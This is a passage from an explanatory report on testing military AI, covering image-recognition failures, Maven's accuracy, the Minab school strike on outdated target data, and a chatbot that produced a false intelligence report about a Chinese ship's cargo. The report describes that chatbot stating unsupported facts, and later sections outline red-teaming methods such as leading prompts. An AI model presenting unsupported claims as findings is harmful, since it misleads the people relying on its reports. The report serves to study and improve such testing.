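A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the annotators agree on only 30 of the 70 vehicles that either of them called a launcher. They may have been careless, their instructions may not have covered a launcher under a net, or the images may be too poor for anyone to tell. An auditor has to look at the disputed images to find out which. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, because a good decoy can fool both of them. For some test images, developers therefore need another source to establish what was on the ground.

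The labels also have to be as detailed as the task requires. Pierson points out that an analyst may need to know only that something is a tank, but for targeting, the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can have legal consequences and affect the risk of escalation. She also stresses that negative examples, pictures without the target, often matter as much as positive ones. Without enough of them, a model is unlikely to learn to tell a launcher from objects that look like one.

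An audit should also look for what the training data lacks. Counting the training images by sensor, angle and number of missiles might have exposed the Air Force's problem before anyone ran the model. In 2024 the NGA started a pilot programme to accredit models that interpret images. The programme examines how developers built and tested a model (NGA, 2024). By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them for Maven, according to a speech by its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). It has since invited companies to submit their models for a 90-day review, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

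### Noticing an unfamiliar input

Even a well-audited model will receive inputs that its developers did not plan for. An ordinary classifier has no "unknown" option, so it divides its confidence among the types it has learned and outputs the one with the highest score.

Shaya found that better data on most vehicles can make this worse for the rest. When none of the vehicle types had training images near the test angle, a network scored 22% across a 45-degree gap. When all but a few types had images at the test angle, accuracy on those few fell to 9%, because the network misclassified most of them as types it had been trained on at that angle. An army could easily get into this position, because it can photograph its own vehicles from overhead whenever it likes but may have only a few oblique pictures of an enemy's new launcher.

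Sometimes a simple check is enough. A drone's software can usually read which sensor is in use and how steeply it is pointing, so it can withhold the confidence score when either is outside the operating envelope. This would have been possible in Simpson's test. Camouflage and new kinds of vehicle are harder to check for because no instrument records them. Developers can instead measure how much an image's features differ from those of the training images, or run several models and see whether they disagree. Both methods need a threshold, which again trades false alarms against misses. Models trained on the same images may also agree on the same mistake.

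*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025) tests techniques that flag a model's likely errors as it runs. The researchers, who included people from the Pentagon and the US Military Academy, built six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather. They trained a detector on each set and tested it on mixed weather that differed significantly from its training data. Simulation let them change only the weather, but a technique that works on simulated fog still needs to be tested on real fog.

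Soldiers can notice problems too. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes US soldiers who saw a Maven algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The developers were attending the Army's exercises and releasing new versions on a 90-day cycle, so they heard the complaint quickly and could act on it. The drop in performance was visible in this case. Users are less likely to catch a model that gives wrong answers with 90% confidence, unless they can check the answers against something else.

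### New images, real and synthetic

The surest remedy is to collect images from the conditions in which the model failed and retrain it on them. Maven had to do this in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that its algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell working tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. US forces gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes staff phoning Microsoft and Amazon and asking for better algorithms overnight. Detection scores recovered, but she also said this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

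The NGA now has a system for building specialised models in the field, and Whitworth said this takes hours or days instead of months. But Pierson writes that secrecy rules also slow retraining, and that approval procedures freeze a model while the enemy changes its equipment.

Civilian images are easier to get. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military images, both as released and after further training on civilian drone images. Merging cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class, "vehicle", made the comparison possible, but it means the scores can't show whether a model would mistake a bus for a tank.

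Synthetic images can fill more specific gaps. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Dutch researchers used image generators to add branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage to photographs of uncovered vehicles. They trained a detector on the original and edited pictures and tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The edited pictures raised the detector's mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision at different levels of recall across all the vehicle types. The edited pictures helped more than pictures with plain black bars drawn over the vehicles, so the realism of the camouflage made a difference.

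Multi-spectral camouflage was harder because the generators' training data contained little of it. The researchers adapted one generator using 14 real examples. This required pairs of pictures showing the same vehicle with and without camouflage. No such pairs existed, so they used the generator to remove the camouflage from real photographs. The final gain was 4.4 points, which is weak evidence of an improvement because the test used 69 photographs of only four vehicle types.

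Synthetic images need to do more than look realistic to a person. Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* summarises a method for checking them that the company developed with Faculty, a British AI firm. Both firms sell AI to armed forces. The method starts by comparing measurable features of the real and synthetic images, such as texture and fine detail. In one comparison, the synthetic images contained less fine detail than the real ones. Many networks are sensitive to this difference, so it can affect their answers even if a person would never notice it.

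The method then examines how a model represents real and synthetic images internally. If the images cluster by origin, the model may have learned to tell real from synthetic instead of target from non-target. Suppose all the launchers in a training set are synthetic and all the lorries are real. The model could classify every training example correctly by recognising the generator's style, and then miss every real launcher. Developers can reduce this risk by including both real and synthetic images of each vehicle type.

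The decisive test of synthetic images is whether adding them to the training data improves results on real images the model has never seen. This requires some real pictures of the new conditions, which developers are short of. The Dutch researchers kept all 303 of their real camouflage test photographs out of training. When such pictures are scarce, they may be more useful for testing than for training.

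New kinds of sensor may also help against camouflage. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) combines infrared images with data on the colour spectrum and on polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. A net that hides a vehicle in one kind of data may not hide it in another. The system runs a separate detector for each sensor and then combines their decisions, so the images do not have to line up pixel by pixel. But a new sensor also causes a distribution shift, as the Air Force found, and developers would have to collect training data for it.

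### What Maven's accuracy figures mean

Maven is the best-documented attempt to use such models in war, but most of its published accuracy figures come from journalists. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure that Defense One reported from the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, gives a much worse figure for early use in Somalia. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* summarises. All these figures describe Maven before 2025, and its algorithms have changed since.

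| Period | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | People, vehicles and buildings, one week into combat trials | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| About 2017 | Early use in Somalia, drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Before 2022 | The Philippines, after training on desert images | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
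| Reported in 2024 | Tanks, various kinds of image | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Kyiv Independent |
| Reported in 2024 | Tanks in snow | 30% | Kyiv Independent |

The first two rows could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If there were 100 vehicles and an algorithm found 80 of them while raising 100 false alarms, its recall would be 80%, and 56% of its detections would be wrong. Recall also depends on whether frames or vehicles are counted. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so their markings flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. An algorithm that recognises a lorry in 80% of frames will almost certainly find it at some point, but it will be irritating to use. Analysts in Somalia soon switched the early algorithms off. They later went back to them with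 a specialist's help, and in one live operation the algorithms found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

Manson said that Maven's staff had struggled to judge their algorithms because they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that even a less accurate algorithm might find targets that nobody would otherwise have looked for, because a person could never search as much territory. The 84% and 60% figures apply only to recognising tanks and don't settle that argument. Military Times repeated the figures in 2026, but applied them to "objects" in general and extended the figure for snow to any bad weather or poor visibility.

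Newer public evidence is mostly about speed or lacks numbers. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that the delay before Maven's models produce a detection had improved by 80% in a year, and he called speed the best measure of progress, though faster detections aren't necessarily more accurate. Camouflage is still a serious problem outside the United States too. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considered it more suitable for large offensives against targets in the open.

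Maven's developers tried to prepare for a war at sea before it started. In 2023 they began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by the summer of 2025 they could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But a successful demonstration does not show how many ships the algorithm would miss or misidentify, and according to Manson its accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want. Some drone boats have only one camera, and spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman that efforts to put target recognition on the drones had not succeeded, partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit into different companies' drones.

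Manson also heard an argument for accepting more errors at sea than on land. In a war, commanders might declare an area of water hostile after giving civilian ships time to leave. An algorithm that could detect a ship there, without identifying it, might then be good enough to use. Safety would depend less on the algorithm's accuracy than on whether civilian ships had left and friendly ones had stayed out.

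## The Minab school strike and outdated target data

Target lists also contain places that have changed since analysts identified them years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US records still described the site as a military facility. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

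Counts of the dead differ. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The Bloomberg investigation reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*), and Iranian officials have also given a total of 175, according to the Miami Herald. A total in the high 150s has the best support because the prosecutor and Airwars published the most detailed counts and nearly agree, although Airwars treats its figure as a minimum.

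### A naval base that became a school

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Brumfiel (2026), satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school's separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented its website, and Newser notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

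In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the analyst's remarks never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. In July 2026 Senator Kaine's office (2026) sent the Pentagon a letter asking why the school had stayed on the target list for so long.

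The New York Times reported that targeting officials had relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The age of the images may not fully explain the error, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground. Either the images were older than that, or the people who used them saw these features and did not recognise a school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was over ten years old. Images of that age could predate the wall.

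### The database and its late replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the official record of such sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds information on other countries' forces and infrastructure. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that MIDB could no longer meet demand. It lacked room for all the information commanders needed, could not use machine learning, and relied heavily on manual updates. Only certain organisations could change the records in a given field, so an analyst elsewhere who spotted an error had to persuade one of them to correct it. Hundreds of planning and operations systems drew on MIDB, including US forces' targeting software, so one stale record could mislead many users.

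In 2018, DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It was meant to take in data automatically, include publicly available information and detect anomalies. Future users also asked for a way to see patterns of activity at a facility over time. At Minab, this might have revealed a school's daily routine.

GAO warned of several problems with the plan. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS, but it was unclear how the agency would check those changes promptly. Such open access would have made it easier to correct the Minab entry, but also to introduce new mistakes elsewhere. The technology for automating updates was immature, and analysts might not be able to understand what the algorithms had done. Hundreds of other systems had to work with MARS, and one early estimate put the cost of modernising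 just three targeting systems at $155 million. Meanwhile, DIA planned only limited improvements to MIDB. GAO recommended a comprehensive plan for consulting the system's users, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed. GAO examined the development of MARS and did not measure how many of MIDB's records were out of date.

The official in charge of MARS later said it was on track to be fully operational in early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the transition was years behind schedule and that US targeting still centred on MIDB when the war began. At least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to it. Old records had also been a problem in the mid-2010s,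 when US target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

### How the old record reached the strike list

By 2026 the name Maven referred both to the Pentagon's image-recognition project and to the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources and lets staff plan and coordinate operations on one screen. The platform can propose targets, suggest weapons and draw up strike plans. According to Military Times, it uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance. In March 2026, after the Minab strike, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a permanent Pentagon programme and told all the services to adopt it by September.

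Before the war, planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on their list. Staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets. It came out as a recommended target for the first day. It then went through the usual reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

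Early reports differed from later ones about the intended target. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* said in March that it was a nearby IRGC facility, which would leave open the possibility that a missile had missed. Later accounts said the school's own site was on the target list. If so, the missiles hit their intended target, and greater precision would not have saved the school.

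The reviewers had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets because diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before this attack Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets also alerted commanders when a record needed to be verified again. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", two of CNN's sources said. Aydogan recounts that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached many fixed sites before the war. That order makes sense for finding a missile launcher before it moves, but it left buildings with some of the oldest records. If many targets carried the same alert, it would have done little to show commanders which targets were wrong.

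The Pentagon also had teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of targets and suggested less dangerous ways to attack them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the mistake.

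### The dispute over Maven's part

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it's not clear why. This would be automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments. The staff apparently trusted Maven to make a check that it may never have been designed to make, which is different from trusting an algorithm's wrong classification.

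Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users often come to expect more of such software than the contract promises. Palantir may therefore be right about the contract and still not have answered the inquiry's criticism, which concerns how people used the product.

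In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, several former military officials blame people and outdated records instead of AI. They say analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or did not enter it in the database. They think AI would probably not have made this mistake. That is plausible for software that compares images or searches the web, but a system that takes its labels from the database would repeat the error.

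The target record's history partly supports the former officials, because people reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, with no attack imminent, and did not correct the error. More time in February might not have helped if reviewers had spent it reading the same entry. But Maven's speed also mattered because it helped Central Command prepare an attack on more than 1,000 targets in a few days, far more than its staff could examine closely. No published evidence shows that Maven misidentified the school in an image or ordered the strike. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders make the decisions.

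The legal question is the same however blame is divided between people and software. Human Rights Watch (2026) points to the military's duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, and calls the strike a violation of the laws of war. In September, UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

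### Why a faster tempo produces more wrong targets

An example shows how speed and old data interact. Suppose that 2% of the entries on a target list are wrong and that a team can thoroughly recheck 40 randomly chosen targets a day. The team finds 90% of the wrong entries among those it checks, and all targets go forward except the ones it finds to be wrong.

| Targets per day | Wrong entries | Caught by the team | Wrong targets attacked |
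|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.72 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.72 | 19.28 |

If nobody rechecked anything, the number of wrong targets would rise in proportion to the tempo, from 1 to 20 a day. With a team of fixed size, it rises much faster. The number of targets grows by a factor of 20 but the number of wrong targets attacked by a factor of about 69, because the team can check most of a short list but only 4% of a long one. If *N* is the number of targets, *p* the share of wrong entries, *K* the number that the team can check and *c* the share of errors it catches, then for any list longer than *K*

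wrong targets attacked = *p*(*N* − *cK*).

Software that speeds up checking as much as planning would avoid the disproportionate increase. If the team could check 800 of the 1,000 targets, about 5.6 wrong targets would remain, 20 times as many as before. The team could also do better by starting with the oldest records or sites close to homes and schools.

The real share of wrong entries in the target data is unknown, and casualty counts can miss errors because a wrong target may turn out to be an empty building. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes. That would be a rate of about 0.007%, but human rights groups and journalists had found other cases, according to the Miami Herald. A commander's count also depends on how hard the command looks for civilian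 casualties.

### Checks that could have caught the error

An expiry date on each record is the most direct remedy for old data. Central Command's commanders could bypass the alerts they received, whereas a stricter rule would keep a target off the strike list until someone had verified it again. The expiry period would also have to be counted from the date of the evidence. If it reset each time an analyst opened the file, the later reviews of the Minab building could have made its record look current while the classification still rested on older images.

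Strict expiry dates for target data would require steady work in peacetime. With 10,000 records and a two-year limit, analysts would have to verify about 14 a day. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

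Analysts could have spotted the change at Minab by comparing a recent image with the one used for the original classification, which was taken before the wall was built. Comparing images from 2019 and 2025 would not have revealed the change, because the building was walled off in both. According to Newser, US procedures also call for another look in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. That gives analysts a chance to catch late changes, but they have to check what the building is now used for as well as whether it is still there.

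Public maps and websites offer evidence that doesn't come from the military's own files. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person, according to Bloomberg News. The school was less than 100 yards from the IRGC's naval installation, so such a check would need to distinguish individual buildings. A wide search around each target would flag every base with a school nearby, and a narrow one would miss a school whose map marker was slightly misplaced. An enemy could also label a base as a school. Software should therefore flag a conflict for investigation rather than remove the target automatically.

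If the databases had been linked, the 2019 remarks could have reached the people choosing targets. But someone must also be responsible for acting on such remarks, or they will go unread in the second system too. Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to review the target afterwards. One possible rule would suspend a target as soon as an analyst questions its identity, until a named official has resolved the question. This would delay attacks on some valid targets, but few buildings that have been on a list for years need to be attacked before someone can check them again.

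The US military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which reviewers check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but it's unclear whether this included formal vetting.

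Vetting helps most when reviewers use different evidence. If five reviewers each caught half of all wrong entries and worked independently, only 1 in 32 errors would get past all of them. If all five relied on the same database entry, they would tend to miss the same errors, and close to half could get through. The many reviews of the Minab site may have offered little protection for this reason, much as the two Patriot batteries' reports in 2003 gave commanders false confidence. At least one reviewer should start from recent images and public sources without being told what the database calls the site.

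### The unpublished inquiry and what Central Command changed

Cooper ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the general submitted a report in April, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, and Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

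The delay could also have slowed the search for similar errors. After a notable strike, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant images and other intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But according to CNN's sources, Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

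Some changes came before publication. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) describes dozens of alterations that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That does not show how many errors they missed or how many false alarms they raised. Staff under pressure could also ignore the new flags, as commanders ignored the old alerts.

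The Pentagon revised its general targeting doctrine in April. According to Bloomberg News, the new version warns against over-relying on AI output without human oversight and says more about reducing civilian harm. It also suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to check whether they agree. Yet it also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would leave people even less time to question a target record. The revision took several years, and it is unclear whether the Minab strike influenced it.

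Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a base, a person also has to change the entry in MIDB. Otherwise, the old classification will remain available to every other system that uses the database.

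## The chatbot-assisted report on a Chinese ship

Unlike the false information about the school at Minab, which had been in a database for years, the error in another case from the war with Iran came from a chatbot. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and almost everything known about it comes from their anonymous sources.

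### What CNN's sources said

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format.

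Some details have more support than others. Four sources told Lillis and Cohen that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes these remarks to two people, which makes the support look broader than it is. The second remark is also a guess about how China would have reacted.

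CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, was involved. The distinction may matter little. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

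It is also unknown what the ship was really carrying, what the analyst typed and what checks the report went through before it circulated. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has said whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error.

Without these details, outsiders can't tell what went wrong. Three senators who wrote to the Pentagon about the case called it a potential hallucination, the usual term for a model making up facts. But the public account fits other faults too. The manifest may have been wrong, or the software may have mixed up two ships' records. The cargo may have been something like a valve, which both nuclear and ordinary plants use. The analyst's question may have suggested the answer, or the second use of AI may have turned "could be" into "is". To find the cause, an investigator would need the analyst's prompts, the documents the chatbot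 used, both of its outputs and the version of the model. The US National Archives has told agencies to keep records of AI use and results if they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command replied to CNN. A Pentagon official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to the "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking their output. One source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

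Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on public reports, so it does not corroborate CNN's account.

### Why language models need different tests

A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one short piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random.

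The vehicle recogniser in the earlier examples could only choose from a list of labels, so testers could compare its choice with the right one. A question about a ship's cargo has no such list of possible answers. Two good answers may share hardly any words, and an answer may be bad even if every statement in it is true, because it omits the most important fact. Testers therefore first have to decide what counts as an error.

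Models also state things that no source supports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes this partly to the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

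*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then do better to say that it doesn't know, because answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average.

HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark of factual errors, includes short factual questions and questions about things that do not exist. War on the Rocks reports that leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of the short questions and made up answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. It doesn't name the models, and the figures are a poor guide to models in use now. HalluLens calculates the error rate on short questions only from those a model tries to answer. A model can therefore lower its rate by refusing hard questions, so refusals have to be taken into account too.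 The models also had to answer from memory, whereas the analyst's chatbot had intelligence to work from, and a model that remembers facts well may still misread a document such as a manifest.

The wording of a question can change the answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models by repeatedly asking them what to do in a simulated crisis. All five models' answers differed in substance from one run to the next. For most of the models, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than chance did.

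Test results also go out of date quickly. An armed force can leave a target recogniser unchanged for years, but suppliers replace general-purpose models every few months, and the Pentagon wants new ones in use within 30 days of release. Even if the model stays the same, a change to its standing instructions or the databases it can search may alter its answers.

### Checking sources and claims

Source tracing means following each statement back to the document it came from. In the ship case, a reviewer could have opened the manifest, found the line describing the cargo and checked that it belonged to this ship and voyage. The reviewer could then have checked whether anything else independently supported the conclusion. If the signals intelligence consisted of someone reading out the same manifest, the report had only one source.

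Some chatbots attach citations to their answers, but people need to check those too. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) examined four commercial products and found that citations fully supported only about 52% of the sentences the products generated, while about 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These products are long out of date, but the two measures, which correspond roughly to recall and precision, are still useful. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite findings made with AI. How much confidence to assign to such findings in a report is still an open question.

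Testers can also check an answer claim by claim. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits a text into short statements that each contain one fact, and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. In its first test, on biographies, the version of ChatGPT available then scored 58%.

An average like this could be misleading for an intelligence report. Suppose a report makes 20 statements about a ship and only the one about its cargo is wrong. The report would score 95% but could still lead troops to board the ship for no reason. Testers should therefore score the statements on which a decision depends separately. Small error rates also add up over a long report. If each of 20 statements has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

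Because a chatbot's answers vary, testers have to ask the same question many times. If it misidentified a cargo in 2% of runs, testers would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. They should also compare neutral wording ("What is this ship carrying?") with leading wording ("Which of these items could be for a nuclear weapon?"). If the answers differ, an analyst shouldn't rely on any one of them. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

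Most of the test manifests should list ordinary cargo. Nuclear components are even rarer than the missile launchers in the earlier example, so false alarms could far outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is very low. The test should also include manifests too vague for anyone to identify the cargo, for which the right answer is "I don't know".

### Red-teaming and tests on staff work

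Testing with typical questions may miss unusual failures, so testers also use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. They might give the chatbot manifests from two ships with similar names, remove the page that describes the cargo, or insist that the cargo must be suspicious to see whether the chatbot agrees.

In January 2025, the Pentagon announced the results of a pilot that used red-teaming to test language models on medical tasks. Its Chief Digital and AI Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that specialises in such tests. More than 200 people, mostly clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. This shows that people who know the work can find many faults, but it does not give an error rate because the participants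 were trying to cause failures.

To learn how often errors would reach a commander, testers need to watch staff do their normal work. They could give analysts old cases with known answers, let half the analysts use the chatbot, and compare the two groups' time taken and errors in the finished reports. The second step in the ship case needs a separate test. Testers could give a model 100 findings that contain words such as "possibly", ask it to put them into the standard report format, and count how many still express doubt.

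In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers recommend treating a model like a human source. They would ask about its record on the specific task, where it tends to make things up and what it does when it doesn't know. They say they aren't AI experts, but these questions are close to what testers measure. Unlike a human source, though, a chatbot may be running on a different model a year later, and its earlier record would then be about the old one.

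The Pentagon has few people to do such tests. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks and cannot independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Its Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer testing procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered standard testing methods, but it did not make any office responsible for assurance or provide money for it.

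More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. At that volume, an error that occurs once in a million prompts would happen dozens of times.

Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China in adopting AI. War on the Rocks accepts the need for speed but argues that poor testing slows adoption, because operators will avoid a model if nobody can tell them where it fails. The analyst in the ship case seems to have had the opposite problem, trusting the chatbot too much. Better testing could help with both problems if staff learn the results.

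### Testing AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps rather than only answering a question. It may choose its own sources, operate other software and keep a memory between sessions. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, promising rigorous testing. The network's agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

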